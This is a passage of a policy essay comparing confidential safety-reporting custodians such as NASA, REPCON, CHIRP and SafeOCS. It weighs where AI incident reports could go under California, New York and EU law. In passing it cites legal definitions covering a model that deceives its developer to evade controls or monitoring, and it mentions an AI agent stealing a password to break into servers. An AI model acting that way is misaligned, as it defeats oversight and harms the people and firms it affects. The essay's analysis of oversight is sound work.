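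The new scheme accepted only self-reports, but the ATSB's announcement appeared alongside a story that showed why reports about others matter. In July 2002 a Saab 340 carrying 30 passengers and two pilots iced up on its way into Bathurst, New South Wales. It stalled twice and came within about 112 feet of the ground. The captain told the airline's chief pilot that a wing had dropped, but blamed turbulence. The matter went further only because a passenger sent the ATSB a confidential report, after an experienced pilot in the next seat explained how serious the event had been. The new scheme would not have accepted that report. CASA had a confidential hotline, but using it would have meant reporting to the regulator.

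Australia restored a broader scheme, REPCON, in 2007, and now runs both. Anyone can use REPCON, including passengers. ATSB's *REPCON* describes how a report moves through it:

1. Staff assess the report and remove the personal details of the reporter and anyone else named.
2. The reporter approves the edited text. Nothing goes further without that approval.
3. The ATSB sends the text to the organisation best placed to deal with the problem.
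4. It forwards the organisation's response to CASA or another regulator, which decides whether to do more.

Unlike NASA's procedure, the Australian one gives the organisation a chance to correct mistakes and gives the regulator both accounts. The employer also learns that somebody has complained, and may be able to guess who. Sullivan wrote in 2001 that the greatest concern under the earlier scheme was organisations trying to identify reporters.

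REPCON also has much stronger legal protection than NASA's system. The Australian Government's *Transport Safety Investigation (Voluntary and Confidential Reporting Scheme) Regulation 2012*, as amended to September 2016, makes the reports inadmissible in court. Employers may not use them to discipline staff, and government agencies may not use them for decisions such as suspending a licence. Evidence from other sources remains usable. The ATSB must return or destroy the original report as soon as practicable. It may keep a name in its database while it needs to contact the person, or if removing the name would make the record less useful. It normally needs a person's consent to disclose their details.

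The ATSB may disclose names to deal with a serious and imminent danger, a deliberately false report or criminal conduct. The last exception is broad because the regulation defines criminal conduct as an offence against any federal, state or territory law, which could include breaches of aviation rules that carry criminal penalties. The ATSB doesn't have to disclose names in these cases, but a reporter who admits such a breach is relying on it not to.

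When an accident investigator runs a confidential scheme, its other work can strain the scheme. The ATSB also receives compulsory reports, which the regulator, CASA, has good reason to want. Rex, an Australian regional airline, accused CASA of pushing for unrestricted access to all reports made to the ATSB, and argued that this would destroy the culture of reporting. Rex had an interest in keeping its own problems from CASA. Reporters may also find it hard to remember which of an investigator's files the regulator can see.

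REPCON must also compete with crash investigations for staff and money, although CASA does not control the ATSB's budget. The scheme seems active at present, with 79 reports published in 2025, according to ATSB's *Influencing safer transport* (2026). Securitas, a similar programme run by Canada's Transportation Safety Board, fared worse. The board moved the programme's investigators onto accidents, nobody followed up the reports, and by about 2000 fewer than 120 were arriving each year.

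### A breach in New Zealand

The clearest known breach happened in New Zealand, which started a confidential scheme in 1988. An analyst knowingly gave a reporter's name to the regulator, the industry lost confidence, and the scheme failed. Sullivan does not say what the reporter had done or whether the regulator acted on the name.

A psychologist and a doctor, both with backgrounds in aviation, then founded a private company to run a new scheme called ICARUS. It was independent of the regulator, which solved the problem that had destroyed the first scheme. The state-owned air traffic control company agreed to fund it for two years. When that money ended, the founders struggled to find more. They fell out, and one tried to continue alone. Private flyers supported the scheme, but the airline pilots' association, which represented an important group of reporters, was less enthusiastic.

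Germany's programme also closed for lack of money, and South Africa's had stopped by 2001. South Africa had started another by 2013, according to Connell, NASA's former programme director. Sullivan blamed the failures abroad on lack of commitment, lack of funding and carelessness about procedures. The paper's evidence is mostly notes from a meeting of people who ran such schemes, so it is more useful for learning what went wrong than for estimating how often.

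### Offshore statistics and pooled airline data

SafeOCS collects reports about offshore oil and gas operations in US waters. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling, sponsors the programme. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, part of a different government department, has operated it since the two bureaus signed an agreement in 2013. Reporting near misses is voluntary for workers and companies, but companies must report certain failures of safety equipment.

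A law written for government surveys, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, protects the reports. The statistics agency may use what it collects only for statistical purposes, unless the person or company that supplied it consents to another use, so the regulator cannot ask for a report and use it against a company. An employee who wilfully discloses identifiable information can go to prison for up to five years. An analyst who did what New Zealand's analyst did would face a much more serious penalty under this law. No comparable statute protects NASA's aviation reports.

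Under the same law, the statistics agency can publish that a type of valve often fails, but it can't tell the regulator which rig has a dangerous one. SafeOCS is therefore better suited to identifying recurring faults than to warning of a single urgent hazard, where the rig's owner has to act on its own information.

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) is the shared pool of airline data that auditors examined in 2009 and the NTSB used after the 2025 collision near Washington. The FAA launched it in 2007 and pays the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the agency, to operate it. Airlines contribute flight data and reports from their action programmes after removing employees' names. MITRE's analysts can look for patterns across competing airlines, but they are not full custodians, because they usually do not know who filed a report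 and so cannot phone that person with questions.

The members' agreements restrict who may query the data and see the results. Because of these limits, airlines share records that a competitor or a lawyer would like to see. But the limits can also keep the records from people who need them, such as the FAA's air traffic arm, which had only limited access before the collision.

### NASA's second regulator

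NASA's railway reporting service, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, dates from a May 2010 agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration. As in aviation, the regulator pays and NASA removes the names from the reports. NASA uses nearly identical forms for the two systems.

Railway companies join by signing agreements with the regulator. These agreements protect workers from government fines and, unlike the FAA's waiver for pilots, from discipline by their employers. Workers whose railway has not joined do not get the same protection, so the companies decide how widely the programme applies. All of the railway reports come directly from workers, unlike most of the aviation reports.

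One custodian can serve two regulators and reuse much of what it has learned, but the same legal protection does not carry over from one field to another. In 2000 NASA agreed to help the Department of Veterans Affairs build a reporting system for its hospitals. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that federal law already protected the department's patient-safety records from legal discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit demand evidence from each other. A space agency can hold privileged records, but NASA's aviation reports lack that protection because Congress has not provided it.

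### Six tests of a custodian

The successes and failures so far suggest six things to ask about any body that might hold confidential safety reports.

1. Does it lack the power to punish? The FAA offered reporters much the same waiver in 1975 as in 1976, but received few reports until NASA became the recipient.
2. Does the law protect what it holds? A court refused to keep Comair's reports out of litigation after the Lexington crash.
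3. Is its money safe from sudden withdrawal by the regulator or the reporting firms? The FAA considered a cut around 2005 that could have closed NASA's system, and ICARUS failed after its sponsor's two years of funding ended.
4. Do its staff understand the work? Only an analyst who knew the limits of cockpit collision systems could see why their reassuring record near Reagan National meant little.
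5. Can its warnings reach someone able to fix the hazard? Controllers at Reagan National proposed moving the helicopter route years before the collision, but they could not move it themselves.
6. Is it free to publish what it learns? United warned its own crews about the approach to Dulles, and TWA's crews never saw the notice.

The table applies these tests to the main models. The judgements are rough, and a scheme that does badly on one test may still work if reporters have other reasons to trust it. The regulator column describes the FAA's programme for its own controllers, and the company column describes airline action programmes.

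| Test | Regulator | Company | Other third parties | NASA (aviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No power to punish | Fails, but promises restraint | Fails, but promises restraint | All pass | Passes |
| Legal protection | Partial | Weak in court | Strong for REPCON and SafeOCS; weak for CHIRP | Partial: binds the FAA, but may not stop a court |
| Secure money | Fails: the regulator controls it | Fails: the airline can leave | REPCON does not rely on the regulator; CHIRP's aviation work, SafeOCS and ASIAS do | Fails: the FAA can cut it |
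| Expertise | Strong | Strong | Strong at REPCON and MITRE; CHIRP relies heavily on volunteers | Strong, but analysts fully process only some reports |
| Route to a fix | Strong: can demand action | Strong inside the company, weak outside | REPCON and CHIRP contact companies directly; SafeOCS cannot identify a site | Partial: can warn, but not investigate or insist |
| Freedom to publish | Weak: several parties must consent | Weak | Strong at CHIRP and REPCON; SafeOCS publishes statistics; ASIAS is mostly closed | Strong |

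REPCON does best overall, with a reasonably good legal basis, funding and expertise. It still depends on an agency whose main job is investigating accidents, and it handles far fewer reports than NASA. The regulator and the company do well on expertise and fixing problems, but badly on almost everything that would make a nervous employee willing to report to them.

NASA's weak points are its funding, its exposure to the courts and its limited ability to get hazards fixed. The last is clearest in Connell's figures. From 2007 to 2016, NASA sent 2,100 alerts and received 887 responses, 304 of them from the FAA. At least 1,213 alerts got no response, although NASA may not have asked for one every time.

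| What the recipient told NASA | Share of the 887 responses |
|---|---|
| Had acted because of the alert | 21% |
| Had begun to act because of it, but not finished | 12% |
| Had already begun to act before it arrived | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
| Gave another answer | About 18% |

In a third of the responses, recipients credited NASA with prompting some action, which is respectable given that NASA can't order anyone to act. But in another third, recipients disagreed with the facts or needed more information. Some may have been defending themselves; others were probably right, since NASA had only the reporter's account.

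### Where the tests conflict

The people who best understand a safety report often work, or used to work, in the industry it describes. CHIRP gets much of its expertise from volunteers with current experience. In 2014 the charity commissioned an independent review from a panel led by a former airline captain who had also held a senior post at the CAA. Most of the other members worked for airlines or an airport. According to Aerossurance's *CHIRP*, the panel wanted to keep the programme broadly as it was but improve its communication with the CAA about outcomes. The members had relevant expertise, but an outsider might reasonably wonder how critical they would be of their own industry.

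Closeness may also affect a single case, such as the one in El Paso, where the FAA's inspector had once flown for the airline. In a small field, an expert may recognise an event even with the names removed. NASA's retired pilots and controllers have the knowledge but no longer depend on an airline for their pay. Their knowledge goes out of date, though, and a new technology has few retired experts to hire.

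A custodian that presses for a fix can lose its neutrality. Connell writes that NASA does not monitor or demand corrective action, because even a subtle appearance of bias could discourage people from reporting. CHIRP is much more willing to take sides. It has said that it sometimes acts as the "conscience" of the industry and the regulator, and it champions causes when it has the resources. Each approach suits its reporters, because someone who has already complained to an employer without success wants an advocate, while a pilot who has broken a rule mainly wants to report it safely.

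Secrecy can also make it harder to fix problems and publish reports. SafeOCS has excellent legal protection partly because the law prevents the statistics agency from doing much with an individual report. CHIRP has weaker legal protection, but it can take a case to the company with the reporter's permission. It published 103 aviation reports in 2023–24, but it could not disguise some cases well enough, so its newsletters discussed those problems only in general terms. Asking for consent solves part of this difficulty by letting the person at risk decide, but a reporter may refuse to let CHIRP pass on a warning that other people need.

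Keeping a reporter's name makes follow-up easier but a breach more damaging. NASA keeps the name only briefly, and after that it has no name to leak. Under REPCON, the ATSB may keep the name for as long as it needs to stay in touch with the reporter, which helps when a company disputes the report. In return, reporters have to place more trust in the ATSB and in the law that restrains it.

A custodian with secure funding may become easier for the regulator to ignore. The CAA's grant to CHIRP pays for regular reports and meetings, so CAA staff have a reason to pay attention to the charity. But the CAA could also withdraw the grant over an unwelcome report. A multi-year grant with a public renewal date would make that harder while keeping most of the benefit.

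These conflicts make it unwise to choose a model by counting how many tests it passes. A failure on confidentiality can end a scheme quickly, as it did in New Zealand. Weak expertise or a poor route to a fix is harder to notice, because reports keep arriving while their value declines. It seems sensible to require a scheme to pass the first two tests, on punishment and legal protection, before it opens, and to improve on the others while it runs. But NASA's scheme has operated for half a century with only partial legal protection, so this order is not a strict rule.

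### Why the number of reports cannot pick a winner

Nobody has run a trial in which different custodians make the same promises to similar workers. The closest comparison is the FAA's transfer of its programme to NASA in 1976, but several conditions changed at once. All other comparisons are between different countries, industries or periods.

NASA expects about 126,000 aviation reports a year, and CHIRP accepted 477 in its latest year, but comparing these totals is misleading. Airlines forward most of NASA's reports, and the FAA's penalty waiver gives American pilots a personal reason to file. CHIRP has no penalties to waive, and it tells people to try their company or the CAA first. The United States also has far more aviation workers. Even the number of reports that people send directly to NASA doesn't fairly measure how much more people trust NASA than CHIRP.

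The number of reports can change greatly while the custodian stays the same. NASA received 45,603 reports in 2007 and about twice as many, 91,970, in 2016, without a comparable increase in its independence from the FAA. CHIRP's aviation total fell from 769 in 2019–20 to 160 the next year, when the pandemic stopped most flying. It rose to 647 in 2022–23 and then fell by almost a quarter. The charity thinks some airline staff held back reports while they waited for the outcome of pay negotiations.

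Ease of filing also affects how many reports a scheme receives. More than 99 per cent of NASA's reports now arrive electronically, and a scheme with a broken website may appear to have lost its reporters' trust. Working culture matters too, and a low number of reports can mean either that a workplace is healthy or that its employees are afraid. CHIRP receives few reports from air traffic controllers, which it attributes to good reporting systems at their employers. It also receives few from baggage handlers and other ground staff, but it attributes this to insecure jobs that discourage people from speaking up.

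Accidents are even harder to use as a measure, because they are few and many other things affect their number. Sullivan asked how many accidents the Australian scheme had prevented and answered, "No one knows." CHIRP has begun to track changes that follow from particular reports, which is more useful than counting reports, but it had noted only three examples by March 2025. A company may also have planned such a change before CHIRP contacted it.

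Much of the evidence comes from the custodians, who have the best access to the facts but also have funders to satisfy. CHIRP published its own falling numbers, which makes its account more credible. New Zealand's failure is on record partly because people who run these schemes tell one another about their problems. A leak that nobody traced would not appear in any of these accounts.

Railways might provide a better comparison, because companies join NASA's programme separately. Researchers could compare similar railways before and after some of them join. That would help show whether confidential reporting improves safety, though the railways that choose to join may already be more careful. To learn whether it matters that NASA holds the reports, researchers would need some railways to use another custodian under the same promises.

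## Where AI incident reports go now, and why they are harder to keep confidential

AI has no reporting channel like NASA's. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but the reports go to governments, and most of the requirements apply only after an incident has hurt somebody. Public databases record incidents that journalists have already covered. An employee who sees a near miss inside an AI company has few protected places to report it.

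### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York revised its Act to bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the two now share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and Article 55 sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.

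| | California | New York | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No; starts 1 January 2027 | Not in practice | Yes, since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of the systems | Providers of models with "systemic risk" |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm and breaches of fundamental-rights law | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
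| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major disruption of infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Can the recipient punish? | No, but the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million | Only over filings and fees; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes | Yes |
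| What stays secret | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | Trade secrets and other confidential information | Trade secrets and other confidential information |

Both states also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

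- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), copies them or changes them without permission, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.
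- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In California's reporting rules, only the clause on deception covers an event that has harmed nobody. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and did nothing with them, the developer would not have to report it to the state. NASA's system, by contrast, mainly collects reports of near misses.

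The California emergency office that receives the reports is like NASA in that it cannot fine anyone, but it may pass reports to other state agencies. No provision stops the state's Attorney General from using a report in a case. A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own published safety framework, and an honest account of an incident might be good evidence of that failure. New York's office must consider sending reports to its Attorney General. Neither state offers use immunity to the person or company that files a report.

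New York has, however, dealt with one of NASA's funding problems. Its Department of Financial Services will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of running the scheme. A company that dislikes how the office handles a report cannot stop paying, and the legislature does not have to appropriate the money every year.

### The European dates and the AI Office

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial copy of the text. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) notice, which introduced draft guidance on reporting, gave the same month. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but did not change the start date of Article 73. The postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2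 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes the reporting duty to start on the later dates as well. That seems sensible, because a provider can hardly report incidents involving high-risk systems before the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply.

Once the duty applies, some reports will go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that the office will supervise systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI within very large online platforms. There are exceptions, including AI in many regulated products. The office can inspect a company's premises, question its staff, impose fines and publish decisions that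 name the company. Other reports will go to national authorities, which must take appropriate measures within seven days. European officials who receive these reports are expected to act on them, unlike NASA analysts, who can ignore a pilot's rule violation when they notice one.

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force and is broader than California's. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives companies two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. A company that follows the code would therefore report such a theft to the AI Office even if California law did not require it to tell the state.

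Most other governments have less in place. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, Davis Polk found no federal reporting standard that could replace New York's.

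### What public databases can and cannot collect

Editors build the AI Incident Database largely from news coverage, and anyone can read it. Sean McGregor started it in late 2018 after noticing that the aviation and nuclear power industries learned systematically from their failures, while AI companies kept repeating one another's. Its entries include a camera system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and the use of deepfakes to get past financial identity checks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a similar AI Incidents Monitor.

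These databases can publish almost anything they hold, since most of it is already public. They do not need to promise confidentiality, and no company can veto an entry. But a journalist can usually find out what an AI system did to its users far more easily than why its developers let it happen. A near miss known only inside the company will not appear at all.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that companies and governments have not contributed their own records as hoped, and blames mainly the fear of lawsuits. A detailed, honest account of how an AI product hurt someone is very useful to engineers, and just as useful to the injured person's lawyer. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. A company lawyer watching that trial would have had good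 reason to discourage colleagues from writing such accounts.

Companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and other records that can serve some of the same purposes. McGregor suggests that in-house lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make that company's products safer but, like United's warning about the approach to Dulles, it would not help competitors. McGregor also recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already run well-accepted systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting.

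### When removing the name does not hide the source

If a government or a charity opened a confidential channel for AI incidents, it would soon run into a problem that NASA rarely has, which is that very few companies build frontier models.

In an imaginary case, five companies, A to E, can train models at the largest scale. An engineer at one of them reports that a safety check was accidentally switched off for a week during training. The custodian removes the names of the engineer, the company and the model, but leaves in three technical details that seem harmless.

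| Detail left in the report | Companies that still fit |
|---|---|
| The training run was at the largest scale | A, B, C, D and E |
| It used an unusual training method, which only two companies have described in public | B and D |
| It was under way in March, after B had already released its model | D |

The details together identify company D, although no single one does. Perhaps a dozen people at D knew about the safety check, so a manager who reads the published account may quickly guess which of them wrote it. A pilot who reports straying from an assigned altitude near a busy airport is much harder to identify, because so many flights could fit the description.

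The small number of AI companies also makes it easy to identify the source of a report by elimination. The FAA could not realistically question every pilot who might have written a report, but a regulator that suspected one of five AI companies could put the same question to all of them in an afternoon. The regulator would then know which company had filed the report, even though the custodian had kept its promise of confidentiality.

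The custodian could leave out the method and the month, or hold the report until similar ones arrive from other companies. With only five possible sources, it might wait a long time. A better option in this case would be to publish only the lesson that companies should confirm safety checks are still running each time they restart training. Other developers could act on that without knowing whose check had failed. But if the fault lay in the unusual training method, a useful warning would have to name the method, and that would narrow the possible sources to B and D.

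California will soon face a version of this problem. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. The law defines these incidents so narrowly that there may be very few. If the office reviews only one in a year, aggregation will not disguise it.

### Details that help competitors and attackers

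An AI company may lose an expensive advantage if a competitor learns how it trained a model, whereas an airline loses little if other airlines learn that its crew misread a chart. The details needed to explain an AI incident are often the ones the company most wants to keep secret. But rival developers could also make the best use of a warning, so a custodian cannot simply withhold the information from them.

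Security is a more serious difficulty. Unlike an aviation report about a confusing clearance, a report about a weakness in an AI system might show an attacker how to exploit it, especially before the developer has fixed it. The custodian's files would become worth stealing, since they might describe unfixed weaknesses at several companies. Destroying reporters' names, as NASA does, would not help, because the technical description is the dangerous part.

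The state laws deal with this mainly through secrecy. California's emergency office must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before it passes on a report, and it must omit anything that would compromise them from its annual report. Both states let developers redact their published safety documents to protect similar interests, as long as the developers describe and justify the redactions where they can.

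These exceptions are reasonable, but a company could easily stretch them to cover findings that are only embarrassing. Accascina's CircleID article on SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing such findings, suggests a better default. Reports would be confidential, but their lessons would be public. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The company could correct errors and point out risks, but it would not have the final say on publication. The time limit seems particularly useful because a weakness that is dangerous to describe today may be safe to describe once every developer has fixed it.

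### Companies and employees as reporters

A pilot who reports to NASA is usually describing their own mistake and is the one who needs protection. At an AI company, different parties may make the mistake, report it and need protection. The company might report an incident through its lawyers, or an engineer might report it without the company's knowledge, and each would want the custodian to keep different things secret.

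If managers skipped a safety test to meet a release date and the model later misbehaved, the company might report only the misbehaviour and the repair, while an engineer might think the skipped test was what mattered most. If the custodian checks the engineer's account with the company, the company learns that somebody has talked. If the custodian doesn't check, it may publish a one-sided story about a company that readers can probably identify. The engineer may also be unable to describe the incident without revealing trade secrets, which the company can agree to release but an employee cannot.

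Under California's law, companies report incidents to the emergency office, which has no power to fine them. The new protections for employees cover disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but do not mention the emergency office. The Attorney General, who can sue the employer, may well be the right recipient for someone who wants to expose serious wrongdoing, but reporting to a prosecutor is intimidating for an engineer who wants to describe a colleague's honest mistake so that others can avoid it.

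The protections are strong for the people they cover. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the disclosures to directors every quarter, except any director the employee has accused.

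But these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer on another team who notices a smaller problem would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which is mainly about violations of law, and most near misses don't violate any. Davis Polk notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower protections.

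### Nothing much to waive

American governments do not license frontier developers or their engineers the way the FAA licenses pilots, so they cannot encourage reports by promising not to suspend a licence. The closest equivalent is in New York, where a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of costs, a requirement more like registering a business than earning a pilot's certificate.

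California could offer to waive its fines, but they are small. They apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company that could face one. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for them if they don't. The EU could offer more, because the AI Office can impose much larger fines and order a company to withdraw a system from the market.

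Companies seem to fear lawsuits most, and a regulator cannot waive someone else's right to sue. The states' public-records exemptions, like NASA's, do not by themselves protect reports from a subpoena. A closer equivalent to the pilot's waiver would be a statute that kept the report out of court but left the victim free to sue on other evidence. Employees would also need protection from dismissal, which neither a waived fine nor a privileged report provides.

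### The disclosures of July 2026

Pilots also know that the FAA may find out about a mistake anyway, because controllers and radar track the aircraft. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article in August 2026, pointed out that an AI oversight body has no similar way to observe what happens inside a developer. It depends on the company to volunteer the evidence, so it has little leverage.

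Flores cited security incidents that AI companies had disclosed the previous month. According to Flores, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion linked to OpenAI on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. This account comes from a reader's comment, which is weak evidence for the dates and does not establish what OpenAI knew during those five days. If the dates are right, Hugging Face knew about the intrusion five days before the public, which found out when OpenAI chose to disclose it.

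California's law probably would not have required a report of such an incident. Without injury or enormous damage, the incident would have qualified only if a model had deceived its developer in the way the Act describes. Even then, the developer would have had 15 days to report it, and the public would not have seen the report. The EU's code of practice might have applied, since it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but those reports are confidential too. On these facts, the public would have learned more from the developer's own announcement than either the Act or the code guaranteed.

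### Should powerful companies have a choice?

An obvious objection to a confidential, voluntary system is that it treats some of the richest companies in the world like individual pilots who could lose their livelihoods by reporting a mistake. A frontier developer has lawyers, controls nearly all the evidence and can decide when everyone else finds out about an incident. If it can also choose which incidents to report and keep those reports secret, it may earn a reputation for openness while hiding the incidents that would hurt it most. It could also refuse to answer questions about an incident by saying it has already reported it in confidence.

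California's legislators similarly found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed. This argument is convincing for serious incidents, because people injured by an AI system and governments that have to respond should not depend on the developer's goodwill.

It is a much less convincing argument against also having a confidential channel. Aviation has long used both. American aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents, and the EU's Regulation 376/2014 combines compulsory and voluntary reports. A duty to report works best for events that a law can define and an inspector can later discover. It works badly for a near miss that only three engineers know about, because nobody could prove that they had kept quiet. Legislators could lower the thresholds for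 compulsory reporting, and the theft of model weights seems an obvious event to include, but some mistakes would still fall below any threshold, and only the people involved could describe them.

Confidential and compulsory reporting can coexist only if a confidential report doesn't count as the compulsory one or extend its deadline. Any legal protection should cover the custodian's copy of the report and leave the company's own logs and emails available to investigators. Otherwise a company could keep damaging evidence from investigators by submitting it in a confidential report. Companies also have a weaker claim to anonymity than employees do, because employees mainly risk retaliation, while companies often want to avoid legitimate criticism.

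The hardest cases are confidential reports that turn out to describe something the company was legally required to report. Someone who misjudged whether an event fell into this category could lose their confidentiality. Pilots who report accidents to NASA run a similar risk, but the definition of an accident is fairly clear. An AI engineer would have to judge whether a model's deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and experts might disagree about that. A custodian could reduce the risk of losing confidentiality by letting people describe an event in general terms, before giving their names, and ask whether the company must report it.

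## Which body could hold confidential AI incident reports

About ten existing organisations could plausibly receive confidential reports of AI incidents. None passes all six tests for a custodian: no power to punish, legal protection for the reports it holds, secure funding, expertise, a route to someone who can fix the hazard, and freedom to publish. A short statute or a longer grant would fix some of these failures. Others are harder to fix because they are part of how the organisation is set up. In an industry group, for example, members would be judging their own incidents.

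### Three proposals

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim (2025), draws on nine reporting systems from other industries and sets out seven design choices. One is who sends and who receives reports. The others are the system's purpose, the kinds of event it covers, whether harm must already have happened, how far reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

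Wei and Heim also distinguish operators that regulate from those that don't, and the choice between them depends largely on the system's purpose. A government that wants to catch violations needs the reports to reach an official who can act on them, but one that wants to learn from near misses will probably receive more reports if they go to someone without that power.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a reporting hub. Reports now go to several recipients, and with a hub someone could notice the same failure at two companies. But whether people have a reason to be candid depends on who runs the hub and what law covers it.

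Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has made the case for a particular operator, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### NIST and its AI centre

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, and it cannot fine an AI developer. It wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incident management, where Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University presented *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*.

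NIST also has some experience investigating failures without punishing anyone. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, it investigates building collapses, including the one that killed 98 people in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Federal law keeps its investigation reports out of lawsuits for damages. That protection wouldn't extend to an engineer's account of a training run, but Congress could write a similar one for AI.

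NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, so its staff could judge whether an account of an incident made technical sense. But CAISI relies on developers to let it test models before release, so it might hesitate to publish a lesson that would embarrass a company whose next model it wanted to test.

Congress may also give CAISI a different job. A draft bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would formally establish the centre within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that developers would have to report accidents to CAISI, which would also license the auditors who inspect them. Those duties would make CAISI much more like the FAA than NASA.

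### CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, already helps companies fix software weaknesses before publishing details of them. It can also offer better legal protection than NIST. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs companies in critical industries to tell CISA about major cyberattacks. The Act keeps those reports out of court and bars governments from using information obtained solely through a company's report to regulate or penalise that company.

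Congress has therefore already enacted most of the legal protections an AI company's lawyer would want, but only for cyber incidents. Those might well include an AI agent stealing a password and breaking into another company's servers, but they would not include someone accidentally switching off a safety check during training.

CISA also has some disadvantages as a custodian:

- It can subpoena a company that fails to file a compulsory report and refer the matter to the Attorney General, so it isn't quite free of enforcement powers.
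- Its department also enforces immigration law. Many AI engineers work in the United States on visas, and some would surely think twice before confessing a mistake to Homeland Security.
- An older law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it temporarily. A reporter needs protection that lasts longer than one budget dispute.

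### NASA or a statistics agency

NASA has half a century of practice in taking reports from people who are nervous about making them, and it has already extended the method to railways. But it would have to hire AI specialists. If each cost $300,000 a year including overheads, the aviation reporting system's whole labour budget would pay for only nine. That might be enough to handle a few hundred reports a year, but not nearly as many as NASA receives from pilots.

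A bigger difficulty is that no single body could promise leniency as the FAA does. An AI developer may face action from California's Attorney General, New York's, the European AI Office and private plaintiffs, and none of them can make promises for the others. A federal statute could bind the American parties but not the European ones.

NASA also has some ties to the AI industry. SpaceX, which flies NASA's astronauts, is one of six companies that have made voluntary AI commitments to the White House. A SpaceX employee reporting an AI incident might reasonably question NASA's independence.

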